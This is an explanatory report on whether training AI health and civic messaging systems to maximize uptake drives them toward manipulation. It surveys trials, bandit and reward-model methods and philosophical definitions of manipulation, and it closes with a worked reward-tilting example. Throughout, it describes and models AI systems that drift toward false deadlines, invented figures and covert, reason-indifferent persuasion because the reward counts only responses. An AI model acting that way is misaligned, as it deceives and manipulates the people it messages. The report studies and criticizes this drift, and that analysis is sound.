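# Does Optimizing AI Health and Civic Messages for Uptake Lead to Manipulation?

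## What it means to optimize a message for uptake

Uptake is the measured response that the sender of a message wants, such as a vaccination, a pill taken, a signature, a donation or a vote. A clinic that wants more patients to get a flu shot, for example, can text different versions of a reminder to random groups of patients and use software to count how many in each group turn up. If the software then sends more of the version that brings in the most patients, it is optimizing the message for uptake. Health services and campaigns have compared messages this way for years. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the messages too, and developers can train a model by rewarding it for the responses its messages get. The concern is that a model trained this way will give people less evidence and use more of whatever else works, including manipulation.

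An Australian trial closely resembled this imaginary clinic. In *The AuTOMATIC trial*, Currie, Totterdell and colleagues (2026) texted reminders about childhood vaccines to parents at 20 clinics between 2021 and 2024. They used four wordings: a neutral one with only the fact that a vaccine was due, one about the benefits to the child, one about the danger of delay, and one about protecting the community. Each could go out two weeks before the due date, on the day, or a week after, making twelve combinations. Another group got no text. After the first 1,500 results, and after every 500 more, software recalculated how well each combination was working and assigned more new parents to the better ones. By the end, it had assigned 1,110 parents to the community text sent a week after the due date and only 380 to the neutral text sent on the day.

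On average, a reminder raised on-time vaccination by about 6 percentage points (plausible range 2 to 11). The neutral wording did somewhat worse than the three persuasive ones, whose effects were hard to tell apart, and no single combination came out best. The allocation rule made neutral reminders rarer without anyone at the clinics deciding that it should. It acted partly on limited early data. Some neutral texts did badly at the first check, so the software sent them less often just when on-time vaccination was at its highest across the whole trial. Currie and colleagues corrected for this statistically but warn that if the correction fell short, the results are biased against the neutral texts.

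### What counts as uptake, and what stands in for it

Anyone measuring vaccination has to decide which providers' doses count and by what date. Currie and colleagues counted a dose only if the clinic that sent the text gave it within 28 days of the due date, and they note that the reminders may have drawn some children from other providers. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at UCLA Health, a hospital system in Los Angeles, in which a text reminder raised Covid vaccinations at UCLA by 3.57 percentage points within four weeks. When the researchers counted doses given anywhere, the gain was 2.1 points. A system rewarded for the larger gain would apparently be rewarded in part for moving patients from one provider to another.

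Civic campaigns can count signatures and donations within minutes, but votes are harder to measure. Official records in the United States show who voted but not for whom, so a campaign that wants to change people's choices can't observe its uptake and has to rely on what voters tell it. Some campaigns now collect this information in bulk. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), candidates in the midterm elections used language models to hold text conversations with voters, recording what people cared about and in some cases trying to change their minds. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) describes campaigns using information the bots collect to shape later messages.

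Even with good records, uptake takes a long time to measure, and the differences between messages are small. Geisinger's *A Prospective Randomized Trial of Personalized Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccinations* (2024), the plan for a flu-text trial at a Pennsylvania health system, called for 25,000 patients per message to detect a difference of 1.1 percentage points, and each patient's result could take up to four months. Few organizations can work on that scale. So the people who build these systems use faster, more plentiful measures that they hope track uptake, such as clicks, replies, stated intentions, and ratings of the message. The cheapest is a simulated audience, in which a language model plays the recipient and judges the message.

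A measure can predict an outcome well and still be a poor guide to which message improves that outcome. *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* (Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) compared two flu shot texts sent the evening before a doctor's appointment. One told patients that a shot had been "reserved" for them, the other that shots would be available, and both asked for a yes or no reply. Of the patients who replied yes, 79% got the shot, compared with 16% of everyone else, so a yes strongly predicted vaccination. The "reserved" text drew clearly more yeses (31.5% to 26.5%), but vaccination rates were 34.6% and 33.2%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with about 3,400 patients in each group. Software rewarded for yes replies would have selected the "reserved" text as the clear winner, even though the trial didn't establish that it led to more vaccinations.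 A small real difference remains possible.

Stated intention has been a less reliable measure of uptake. Dai and colleagues also showed their Covid reminders to people online and asked whether they would get vaccinated. A video correcting misconceptions about the vaccine raised intentions, but wording that invited people to "claim your dose" did not. Among real patients, only the wording raised vaccinations. *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports later trials on Covid boosters, in which messages that had raised intentions online were sent to patients and produced no detectable gain over a simple reminder. This matters for anyone looking up whether, for example, fear works, because a 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found that intention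 was the outcome researchers measured most often and that only two of the studies it covered took place in the field.

### Four ways of learning from responses

The simplest method is the A/B test, in which the sender randomly assigns people to version A or version B and compares the results. A test can have more than two versions. *A guide to megastudies* describes one that compared 22 flu texts on nearly 700,000 customers of Walmart's pharmacies. Random assignment matters because otherwise the groups may differ in ways that affect the result. Evernorth's *Could a more personal approach improve flu season outreach?* (2026) reports on AI phone calls about flu shots to more than 83,000 people. Those who stayed on the line for the whole conversation had a vaccination rate of 28%, against 17 to 19% in comparable populations. But as Evernorth acknowledges, people willing to talk to a machine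 about flu shots may well have been more likely to get one anyway. In an A/B test, the sender learns the result once, at the end, and a person usually decides what to do with it. Often the versions differ little. When Kaiser Permanente tested emails about the flu vaccine's benefits for the heart on 3.6 million patients in 2024, the emails did no better than the usual reminder.

A bandit algorithm learns which messages work best while they are still going out. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds has to split the coins between trying them all and playing the one that has paid best so far. *Protocol for an automated, pragmatic, embedded, adaptive randomised controlled trial*, the plan for a trial of clinic-attendance reminders in Botswana, describes a common method called Thompson sampling. Every 24 hours the software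 estimates the probability that each message is the best one, and it sends the next day's messages in those proportions. A text with an 80% chance of being best would go to 80% of the next day's families. The Australian software used a similar but more cautious rule, which also gave extra weight to messages it had little data on. A contextual bandit also uses facts about the situation to choose. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of online advertising, where the best ad depends on the page it appears on. A reminder system could similarly send one text to younger people and another to older people.

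Both methods need real people to respond to every message under test. A reward model avoids this because it is trained on past responses to predict how well a new message would do. Its prediction serves as the reward, the number that training is designed to increase. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta, which owns Facebook, built for advertising. The researchers collected old ads in which the advertiser had varied the text but kept the picture and target audience the same. For each pair of texts, they marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred and trained a model to score it higher. The model could then score ad text that no one had seen.

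The last step is to use that score to train the language model. In reinforcement learning, a system tries outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that received a high reward. Meta's language model wrote ad text, the reward model scored it, and training made high-scoring text more probable. The team subtracted a penalty when the model strayed too far from its starting point and another for length, because the model tended to write ads that were too long. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those who had the trained model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those whose model had only learned to imitate good ads. The test covered ads that ask for an immediate action, a category that includes donations and sign-ups as well as purchases.

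Meta's training used a reward model as a proxy for clicks, and clicks as a proxy for the purchases most advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues describe purchases as the true goal but too rare to train on. A health agency that copied the method would have the same gap between a click on "book now" and a vaccination.

### Choosing messages and generating them

An A/B test or a bandit algorithm usually selects from a fixed list of messages. The worst it can do is send everyone the worst message on the list, and people can read the list beforehand. In the Australian trial, a community group of twelve helped write the texts, and 89 parents commented on whether they were appropriate. Geisinger planned to use machine learning to pick the text likely to work best for each patient, but still from a list of 12 that people had written.

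When a language model writes the messages, there is no fixed list to choose from. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in one of the set-ups they tested with 54 people over a month. Each day, a bandit chose among four types of message encouraging people to walk more (reminders to track one's own activity, benefits of exercise, costs of inactivity, comparison with others), and a language model then wrote the text. This kept the bandit's choices easy to inspect, though the wording was open-ended. Participants rated the model's messages at about 3.8 out of 5 and the fixed templates at about 2.7, but the model's messages were longer, which may explain some of the difference. The bandit's reward was this rating, not the number of steps participants walked.

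In that study, only the bandit learned from the ratings, and the language model did not change. At Meta, the responses changed the language model itself. This is the most worrying case, because training can lead a model to a phrase, claim or tactic that no person proposed. Meta's advertisers at least saw each suggestion and could refuse it. A campaign can't review every message from a bot that holds thousands of conversations a day, so it can approve only the material and instructions the bot starts from.

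### Kinds of appeal

Asking whether training changes what messages are like requires names for the ways a message can work. These sample sentences all promote the same flu vaccine.

| Kind | How it works | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence appeal | Gives facts, figures or reasons bearing on whether the action is worth taking | "In a season when the vaccine is a good match, it cuts the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by about 40 to 60%." |
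| Narrative appeal | Persuades through a story or testimony | "Maria skipped her flu shot last winter and spent her daughter's birthday in a hospital bed." |
| Emotional appeal | Arouses a feeling such as fear, guilt, hope or pride | "Imagine knowing that your grandson caught it from you." |
| Social pressure | Invokes what others do or will think | "Most of your neighbours have had their shot. Have you?" |
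| Nudge | Changes how the choice is presented, without banning options or changing costs much | "Your flu shot is reserved for Tuesday at 10." |

The last four are often called non-rational appeals, because they can influence people by means other than giving reasons. The label is neutral, and the categories overlap, so two careful people sorting messages into them will disagree about some. Maria's story arouses fear and also reports something that flu does to people. One of the booster texts that Saccardo and colleagues sent told patients that the chances of severe or lasting Covid symptoms were "higher than many people realize". This is a factual claim, though it gives no figure, and it is surely meant to unsettle.

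### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of AI persuasion tend to conflate three questions: whether training on uptake changes the mix of appeals in messages, whether it makes them less true, and whether it makes them manipulative. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the others.

In this report, drift means a change in the mix of messages that results from training and that nobody asked for. It is the easiest of the three to check, by counting the messages of each kind before and after training. The Australian software's shift away from neutral texts is a mild example, and every text it shifted to had passed the same review by parents.

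Whether a message misleads doesn't depend on whether it appeals to emotion or cites statistics. A father's account of losing a child to flu may be entirely accurate, while accurate statistics can mislead. The UCLA trial supports at least three honest headlines about the same reminder: it raised appointments by 84%, vaccinations at UCLA by 26%, and vaccinations overall by 2.1 percentage points. Someone who hears only the first will be misled, but training a system to maximize response does nothing to favor the third. Generated messages may also contain fabrications, which are factual claims unsupported by the evidence the system has. Messages from human-written lists can have similar problems. "A flu shot has been reserved for you" is true only if the clinic has set a dose aside, and the three most successful texts in the 19-message flu study that Buttenheim and colleagues took part in all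 used such wording.

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that tricks, bypasses or exploits a person's judgment. A message's mix of appeals and its accuracy don't reliably show whether it is manipulative. A bare reminder gives a forgetful patient no reasons to act, but few people would object to it. An accurate sentence about infant deaths is more objectionable when it is sent to an anxious new mother at three in the morning because a model has learned that she answers at that hour. Explaining exactly what is wrong with that message requires an account of manipulation, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

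## How legitimate influence is told apart from manipulation

The clinic that texts an anxious new mother at three in the morning tells her nothing false and leaves her free to ignore it. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what makes an influence in that gap manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, describes a long list of rival accounts and a difficulty for nearly every one. (Its author, Robert Noggle, defends one of them.)

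The accounts are easier to compare on fixed examples. Suppose a clinic wants its patients to get a flu shot, which would be good for nearly all of them, and is considering five messages:

- A true photograph of a sick child. A six-year-old with flu lies in a hospital bed, on oxygen, above the clinic's phone number.
- A true but unrepresentative testimonial. "I haven't had so much as a cold since I started getting my flu shot," from a real patient. Flu shots don't prevent colds.
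- True statistics chosen one-sidedly. "The flu shot has cut the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by as much as 60%," with no mention of the years when it did much less.
- A false deadline. "Flu shots end this Friday," when the clinic will go on giving them until spring.
- An invented figure. "Unvaccinated people in this county were 11 times as likely to end up in hospital last winter." Nobody has counted.

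### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it, or if it defeats the assumptions people normally rely on to work out what is going on. The manipulator must intend to hide the influence and must succeed. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness and often target a particular person's weakness, which makes the manipulation worse, but the definition requires neither.

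The account works best for cases like one from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported that, according to a leaked Facebook document, advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook denied that it targeted ads this way. Susser and colleagues argue that the practice would plainly be manipulative if it had happened, since few teenagers would know why an ad had appeared just then. The same reasoning applies to the mother, who knows that the clinic wants her baby vaccinated but not that software timed the message because she tends to answer when she is worn out.

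Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to defining manipulation as hidden influence. The philosopher Anne Barnhill imagines a father, Mike, who thinks New York is dangerous and keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She feels terrible and cancels the trip. Mike has hidden nothing, yet most people would say that he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues say he didn't. In their view, if she couldn't resist, Mike coerced her, and if she could, she gave in to a bad reason. This answer preserves the definition, but a guilt trip doesn't look much like either coercion or ordinary persuasion.

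Making manipulation depend on success also creates a problem. Klenk points out in *(Online) Manipulation* that a salesman's trick would then not count as manipulation if the buyer saw through it. That puts the burden on the victim to be alert, and it suggests that the remedy is to educate the public rather than restrain the sender. Susser and colleagues partly answer this, because in practice they assess "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. That standard doesn't require proof that a given patient was fooled.

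Susser and colleagues discuss the frightening pictures that some governments require on cigarette packs. They don't count these as hidden influence, because an ordinary smoker can tell why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. It would be different if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to require them.

### Influence that goes around reason, or weakens it

Another common definition, that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, is either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, it covers little beyond subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine. It leaves out exaggeration and sulking, because the people subjected to them are still thinking. Taken loosely, it counts every non-rational influence, which is far too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. A good suit worn on one day is poor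 evidence of what an applicant is like on other days, but it would be odd to call wearing it manipulation.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has tried to find a middle position. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he counted an action as manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate before they choose. Susser and colleagues objected that "sufficiently" hides a value judgment, since somebody has to decide how much engagement is enough. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the opening chapter of his book on the subject, he defines manipulation as influence that "does not respect" that capacity. The new definition does not depend on how much engagement there is, but somebody still has to decide what respect requires.

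The definition is most convincing when every statement is true. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, describes a property company that gets would-be tenants to focus on the monthly rent and not on electricity, water and repairs, which are very expensive. The tenants are reasoning, but the company has arranged for them to reason badly. The one-sided flu statistics work the same way. The testimonial resembles another of Sunstein's examples, a useless pain remedy sold on truthful quotes from satisfied customers, which he classes as deception without lying. The photograph is harder to classify, because a frightening picture could start someone thinking or stop them, and the definition doesn't settle which a given picture does.

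In *Between Reason and Coercion*, Blumenthal-Barby (2012) abandons the word "manipulation" for health care. The older bioethics literature applied it to nearly everything between argument and threats, including a professor's offer of extra credit for attending a lecture. Blumenthal-Barby calls these influences "nonargumentative influence" and divides them into those that bypass reasoning, such as defaults and framing, and those that counter it, such as social pressure and aroused emotions. Whether an influence of either kind is wrong depends on whether it blocks or burdens any options, whether people know about it and how it works, whether they would accept it if they did, and what they can expect from the person influencing them.

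People expect doctors to be open with them, so they mind when a doctor quotes only relative risk, because it sounds bigger, to get a patient to take a preventive cancer drug. A shopkeeper who puts the expensive goods at the front is doing something similar, but that bothers almost nobody. The sender's attitude matters too. Blumenthal-Barby imagines two doctors who show a patient the same vivid video about what could happen without surgery. One thinks it will help the patient appreciate the danger, while the other thinks the patient is an idiot who can only be scared into surgery. If the patient senses the second doctor's contempt, the video damages the relationship.

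Asking what influence people would accept is a difficult test to apply because, as Blumenthal-Barby concedes, the answer depends on how the influence is described. Patients may object to a doctor who quoted survival rates "to increase the likelihood" of consent but not to one who did so to avoid frightening them, though both descriptions could fit the same conversation. An uptake-trained system is hard to describe in the kinder way, since the software chose the picture because more people booked after seeing it.

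### Faulty beliefs, feelings and attention

Noggle's account assumes that states of mind have standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and an emotion should suit the situation. On his 1996 version, to manipulate people is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. The model case is Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs, baseless suspicions and unfounded jealousy. This account is easy to apply to most of the flu messages. The false deadline produces a false belief, and so does the testimonial if readers conclude that the shot stops colds. The photograph is acceptable if the fear it arouses is proportionate to the danger.

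This account has more trouble with pressure. A teenager who nags for a phone, or friends who push someone to smoke, may not create a false belief or a misplaced feeling in anyone. Some philosophers therefore treat pressure that falls short of coercion as a form of manipulation. Faden, Beauchamp and King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a patient who takes a drug only because the doctor will be upset otherwise. In 2025 Noggle revised his own account to cover such cases. In the revised version, manipulation works by inducing either a faulty state of mind or a choice that goes against the person's own better judgment, both of which he counts as mistakes. It isn't obvious that pressure always works this way, since the patient may have sensibly judged that keeping a good relationship with the doctor was reason enough to take the drug.

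Philosophers also disagree about whose standards determine what counts as a faulty state of mind. In Noggle's 1996 account, manipulators try to induce a state that they themselves regard as faulty, so a sincere campaigner who spreads panic that he shares would not be a manipulator. Other philosophers say that the state must actually be faulty, which would make the campaigner a manipulator. Only this second version is of much use for judging software, which may not regard anything as faulty.

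Barnhill's 2014 definition adds a condition about the target's self-interest. Manipulation is directly influencing people's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals, in ways that are "typically not" in their self-interest or are likely not to be in the present case. The clinic's false deadline meets this condition even if the shot is good for the patient, because the condition applies to the way the person falls short, and false beliefs about deadlines typically make people worse off. The condition does excuse some kindnesses, such as telling a nervous patient "you'll hardly feel it" when he will feel it a bit.

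Whether a message serves its audience's self-interest is still an awkward test for manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a friend from going back to an abusive partner. He may well be justified, and the friend is better off, but a more honest method still seems preferable. Self-interest also has little to do with many civic appeals. People who donate to famine relief aren't trying to benefit themselves, so it would be strange to judge an appeal for their money by whether they benefit.

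### Influence indifferent to reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by how the manipulator chose the method. Someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be to do, think or feel it. Roughly, the manipulator would have used the method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators often plan carefully.

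The account explains open manipulation well. Klenk describes a woman approaching 30 who notices more and more ads for baby products. She works in online marketing and knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. On this account, the ads are manipulative because the advertisers don't care whether they give her any reason to want a child.

The obvious objection is that, under Klenk's definition, almost everyone who sells anything is a manipulator, and so are parents who hurry small children into their coats. Klenk accepts this, but replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition and that much of it is permissible. Calling a message manipulative is then a much weaker criticism, and a clinic told that its texts are manipulative in Klenk's sense could reasonably ask whether it has done anything wrong.

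His wording also omits reasons against doing what the manipulator wants. A nurse might quote a vaccine's effectiveness only from its best years, because those figures show patients a genuine reason to get the shot. That nurse isn't indifferent to revealing reasons, and so apparently isn't manipulating anyone. Under most of the other accounts, the same message would be manipulative.

### Verdicts on the five messages

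The table applies these philosophers' definitions to the five messages, which none of them judged. The last column uses Blumenthal-Barby's questions to assess whether each message's influence is acceptable, and the other columns show whether it is manipulative.

| Message | Hidden influence (Susser and others) | Disrespect for reflective choice (Sunstein) | Faulty state of mind (Noggle) | Faulty state, against self-interest (Barnhill) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Acceptable from a clinic? |
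|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True photograph of a sick child | No | Unclear | Only if the fear outruns the danger | Only if such excess fear tends to hurt people | Depends why the clinic chose it | Probably |
| Unrepresentative testimonial | Yes, if readers take it as typical | Yes | Yes, if readers think the shot stops colds | Yes, on the same condition | Probably | Probably not |
| One-sided statistics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if chosen to show a real reason | No |
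| False deadline | Yes | Yes, and a lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Invented figure | Only if someone meant to mislead | Yes | Yes, unless it happens to be true | Yes, unless it happens to be true | Yes | No |

The accounts agree about the false deadline and disagree most about the photograph. By most of them, the statistics are more manipulative than the photograph, even though statistics look like evidence and the photograph looks like an emotional appeal. Checking a system's messages for manipulation by counting emotional words would therefore miss some of the worst ones.

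A person who made up the invented figure would be lying, but a language model that produced it may be closer to what Sunstein calls a confabulator, someone with a memory disorder who fills the gaps with falsehoods without knowing they are false. The patient who reads the figure is equally misinformed in both cases.

Some philosophers doubt that any single definition of manipulation will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that none of the features usually listed, such as deception or pressure, is necessary or sufficient. Barnhill suggested in 2022 that, for practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. This is sensible advice for anyone testing a message-writing system, because people who disagree about whether a text is manipulative can often agree that its deadline is false.

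### Is an appeal to emotion suspect in itself?

The photograph divides the accounts because it works on feeling, and there is a long-standing suspicion of influence that does. Laid out in steps, the argument for this suspicion goes roughly as follows:

1. Respectful influence gives people reasons that they can weigh.
2. An appeal to emotion works by arousing a feeling, and a feeling is not a reason.
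3. Influence that works by something other than reasons goes around a person's judgment or distorts it.
4. Influence that goes around or distorts a person's judgment is manipulative, or at least suspect.
5. So appeals to emotion are manipulative, or at least suspect.

Most of the problems are in the second step. A feeling can be a response to a reason even if it isn't a reason itself. To fear something is to see it as dangerous, which can be accurate or inaccurate, and this is why Noggle can say that an emotion meets or misses a standard. A parent who has read that flu sometimes kills healthy children, and feels nothing, knows the fact but may not have taken it in. The photograph could improve that parent's decision, and Blumenthal-Barby's respectful doctor shows the video for this purpose. Hope can also improve a decision. A smoker who has failed to quit four times may wrongly believe that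 trying again is pointless, and a true story about someone who succeeded on the fifth attempt corrects that belief partly by making success feel possible.

The third step is doubtful too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic depictions of what happens to people who text while driving, which don't seem obviously manipulative even when viewers learn nothing new from them. Appeals to the Golden Rule ask people to imagine being on the receiving end, and it is hard to believe that all such moral persuasion is improper. Guilt can also be deserved, and making a man feel guilty may not be manipulation if he really is about to do something seriously wrong.

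Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that if some emotional appeals count as rational, somebody has to say which ones. According to the encyclopedia, this is close to the question the argument was supposed to answer. Whoever answers it has to define "fitting" as more than just "acceptable".

At least for health risks, fitting fear can be defined more precisely as fear that roughly matches how bad the harm is, how likely it is for this person, and how much the proposed action would reduce the risk. By that standard, the photograph is only partly fitting. It shows very well how bad flu can be for a child but not how often that happens, so a parent could come away far too frightened. Stating the actual risk would help. The standard also applies to figures, since "as much as 60%" can create as much unfounded hope as an image of a smiling grandmother.

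So the argument fails as a general objection to emotion. A narrower worry remains, which is that a feeling can move people just as strongly when it doesn't fit the facts. A sender who looks only at how people respond can't tell whether the feeling fits the facts.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

A human sender can at least be asked what he was trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever increases a target behavior, such as voting for a particular candidate. Such an algorithm could easily end up using methods that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, but no person did, and the algorithm presumably has no intentions.

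One response is that manipulation requires an intention, so AI messages optimized for uptake aren't manipulative without one. Susser and colleagues come close to this view, since they require that somebody intend the hiding. This requirement seems too lenient. Even among people, manipulation may require very little intention. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Manne thinks the gifts are manipulative even though the woman doesn't consciously mean to make her relatives feel guilty. Other philosophers say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like".

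Computer scientists need something they can test. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the possible definitions along four dimensions:

- Incentives. Does the training reward the system for changing what a person believes, wants or does? For any system trained on uptake, it does.
- Intent. Does the system behave as if it chose its action in order to bring about that change? This is a question about patterns of behavior, so nobody has to settle whether the system has a mind.
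- Covertness. How far is the person unaware of what the system is doing to influence them?
- Harm. Does the person end up worse off?

Under one proposed definition, a system is manipulative if it acts as though it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone. Harm isn't part of the definition, so a system can manipulate people into something good for them. The Australian vaccine reminders from the first section involved a strong incentive, because the software favored whatever wording got children vaccinated. But they weren't very covert, at least if parents understood what a reminder from a clinic is for. The message to the mother at three in the morning has the same incentive and is much more covert.

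Covertness is the hard part to measure. A patient may know that a message is meant to get her vaccinated and that software wrote it, but not that it mentions her grandson because people her age respond to grandchildren. It isn't clear how much of this she has to understand before the influence stops being covert. The definition also has the same problem with guilt trips, since it would not count a chatbot's openly nagging people until they sign a petition as manipulation.

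Klenk's account fits these systems better, because indifference doesn't require an intention to manipulate. If the only reward is for booked appointments, a message that explains the vaccine's benefits earns the same reward as one that doesn't, provided they bring in equally many patients. If the message without reasons brings in slightly more, training reinforces it. Anyone can check the reward for this indifference without working out what the software intends.

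Suppose the system settles on a balanced, accurate summary of the evidence because that happens to work best on the clinic's patients. By Klenk's test the choice is still manipulative, because the system would have dropped the summary for anything that worked better. Yet the patient receives exactly what an honest doctor would have sent. Klenk's account is therefore good at showing what is wrong with a way of choosing messages but poor at judging the messages themselves, and the reverse is true of the faulty-state account.

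Klenk also suspected that machines couldn't aim to reveal reasons, since most of them couldn't grasp causes, let alone what makes something a reason. This view looks dated for language models, which can explain quite well why a fact bears on a decision. But being able to give reasons doesn't help if the reward doesn't depend on them. A more serious qualification is that training on uptake usually starts from an existing model. Meta's ad-writing model was penalized for straying too far from its starting point, and a penalty like that would preserve some of whatever honesty the original model had, leaving the system only partly indifferent to revealing reasons.

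Software without aims doesn't strictly satisfy Klenk's definition, which requires someone who is trying to get a result. But the clinic is trying to get patients vaccinated, and it has chosen a method without asking whether the method shows them why they should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar option, on which an algorithm counts as manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. This seems the most useful answer for health agencies and campaigns, because it identifies somebody who could have acted differently, even if they meant no harm. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* describes "unwitting manipulation" as a growing risk now that generative AI can produce the content itself.

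### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) separates two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up believing or doing. Process harm comes from how the system got them there, and it is mainly harm to their ability to make up their own mind. By this distinction, a false deadline that gets a healthy man vaccinated can harm him even if the vaccination does not and he never finds out. The paper classes AI persuasion as rational when it relies on relevant facts and sound reasoning, and as manipulative when it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. Google DeepMind researchers have since run experiments with definitions of this kind.

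Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. The man with the false deadline suffers process harm but gets a good outcome. A woman with a rare allergy to a vaccine ingredient might read a scrupulously fair summary, decide to get the shot and end up in an emergency room, which is outcome harm without process harm. A clinic that counts vaccinations and side effects will detect her reaction but not the false deadline used on him.

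Sarah Buss disputes that the process is harmful in itself. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, so manipulation doesn't take away their autonomy, and that people welcome a good deal of it, for instance in courtship. Blumenthal-Barby replies that welcoming it from a lover doesn't mean welcoming it from a doctor. She might let her husband charm her into taking out the garbage but still object to a physician who charmed her into taking a medication. Manipulation can also undermine trust, since patients who discover that Friday's deadline was false may not believe the next one, even if it is real.

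Using mental shortcuts to persuade is also harder to condemn than the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues suggests. Trusting a doctor is a shortcut, and usually a good one for people who can't evaluate a vaccine trial themselves. The message "your doctor recommends this" relies on that trust. If the doctor does recommend the shot for good medical reasons, it's hard to see what the patient has lost. Whether the message counts as manipulation depends largely on whether "taking advantage" of a shortcut means using it or abusing it.

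For vaccines, at least, there is often good evidence about which outcome is better for the patient, and a health agency can try to weigh the lives saved against the damage done by a misleading message. A campaign seeking votes can't excuse its methods this way, because the election is supposed to let people decide whether they are better off voting for its candidate.

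## What theory predicts when only the response is rewarded

A clinic that rewards its message-writing model only for booked appointments can predict roughly how training will change the messages. It needs to know what the model wrote before training, how many people book after each kind of message, and how far training lets the model move from its starting point. The formula that combines these three has no term for whether a message is true or gives reasons, so these qualities matter only if they affect how many people book.

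### The formula and where it comes from

Many developers train language models as Meta trained its ad writer, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting point. If the training reaches its optimum, the share of each message is

π*(m) ∝ π₀(m) · exp(r(m)/β)

- m is a message, or a kind of message.
- π₀(m) is the share of the starting model's messages that are m, and π*(m) is the share after training.
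- r(m) is the average reward for m. Here it is uptake, so a message that 10% of people act on has a reward of 0.10.
- β is the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small β lets the reward dominate.
- exp(r(m)/β) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r(m)/β.
- ∝ means "proportional to". To get the shares, work out the right-hand side for every message and scale the results so that they add up to 100%.

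*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this mix maximizes the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(m)/π₀(m)) over the messages the trained model sends. At the best mix, moving a little probability from one message to another can't increase this value. So r(m) − β·log(π(m)/π₀(m)) must be the same for every message, and solving for π(m) gives the formula. Without the penalty, the optimal model sends everyone the single message with the highest reward.

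The same formula appears in statistical physics and control theory, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the effect as "exponentially tilting" the starting model by the reward. Training reweights what the model already writes, so a message that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, though language models give almost any message at least a tiny probability.

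### A worked example

Suppose a clinic's model starts by writing 70% evidence messages, 25% narrative messages and 5% messages with a false deadline. These have uptake rates of 10%, 11% and 13%, respectively. The figures are invented, but gaps of about a percentage point are typical of real trials.

| | Evidence | Narrative | False urgency | Overall uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 25% | 5% | 10.4% |
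| Strong penalty (β = 0.05) | 64% | 28% | 8% | 10.5% |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.01) | 29% | 29% | 42% | 11.5% |
| Weak penalty, with 0.03 subtracted from the reward for false urgency | 49% | 48% | 3% | 10.6% |

When β is 0.01, each extra point of uptake multiplies a message's share, relative to the others, by about 2.7. False urgency leads evidence by three points, so its share relative to evidence grows about 20-fold. For every 10,000 patients, about 3,700 more receive a false deadline, but only 115 more get vaccinated.

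The penalty keeps the model from sending only messages with false deadlines. Doing so would raise uptake to 13% but incur a penalty of 3 points, leaving 10, less than the 10.4 it started with. At the optimum, uptake is 11.55% and the penalty is 0.68 points, leaving 10.87.

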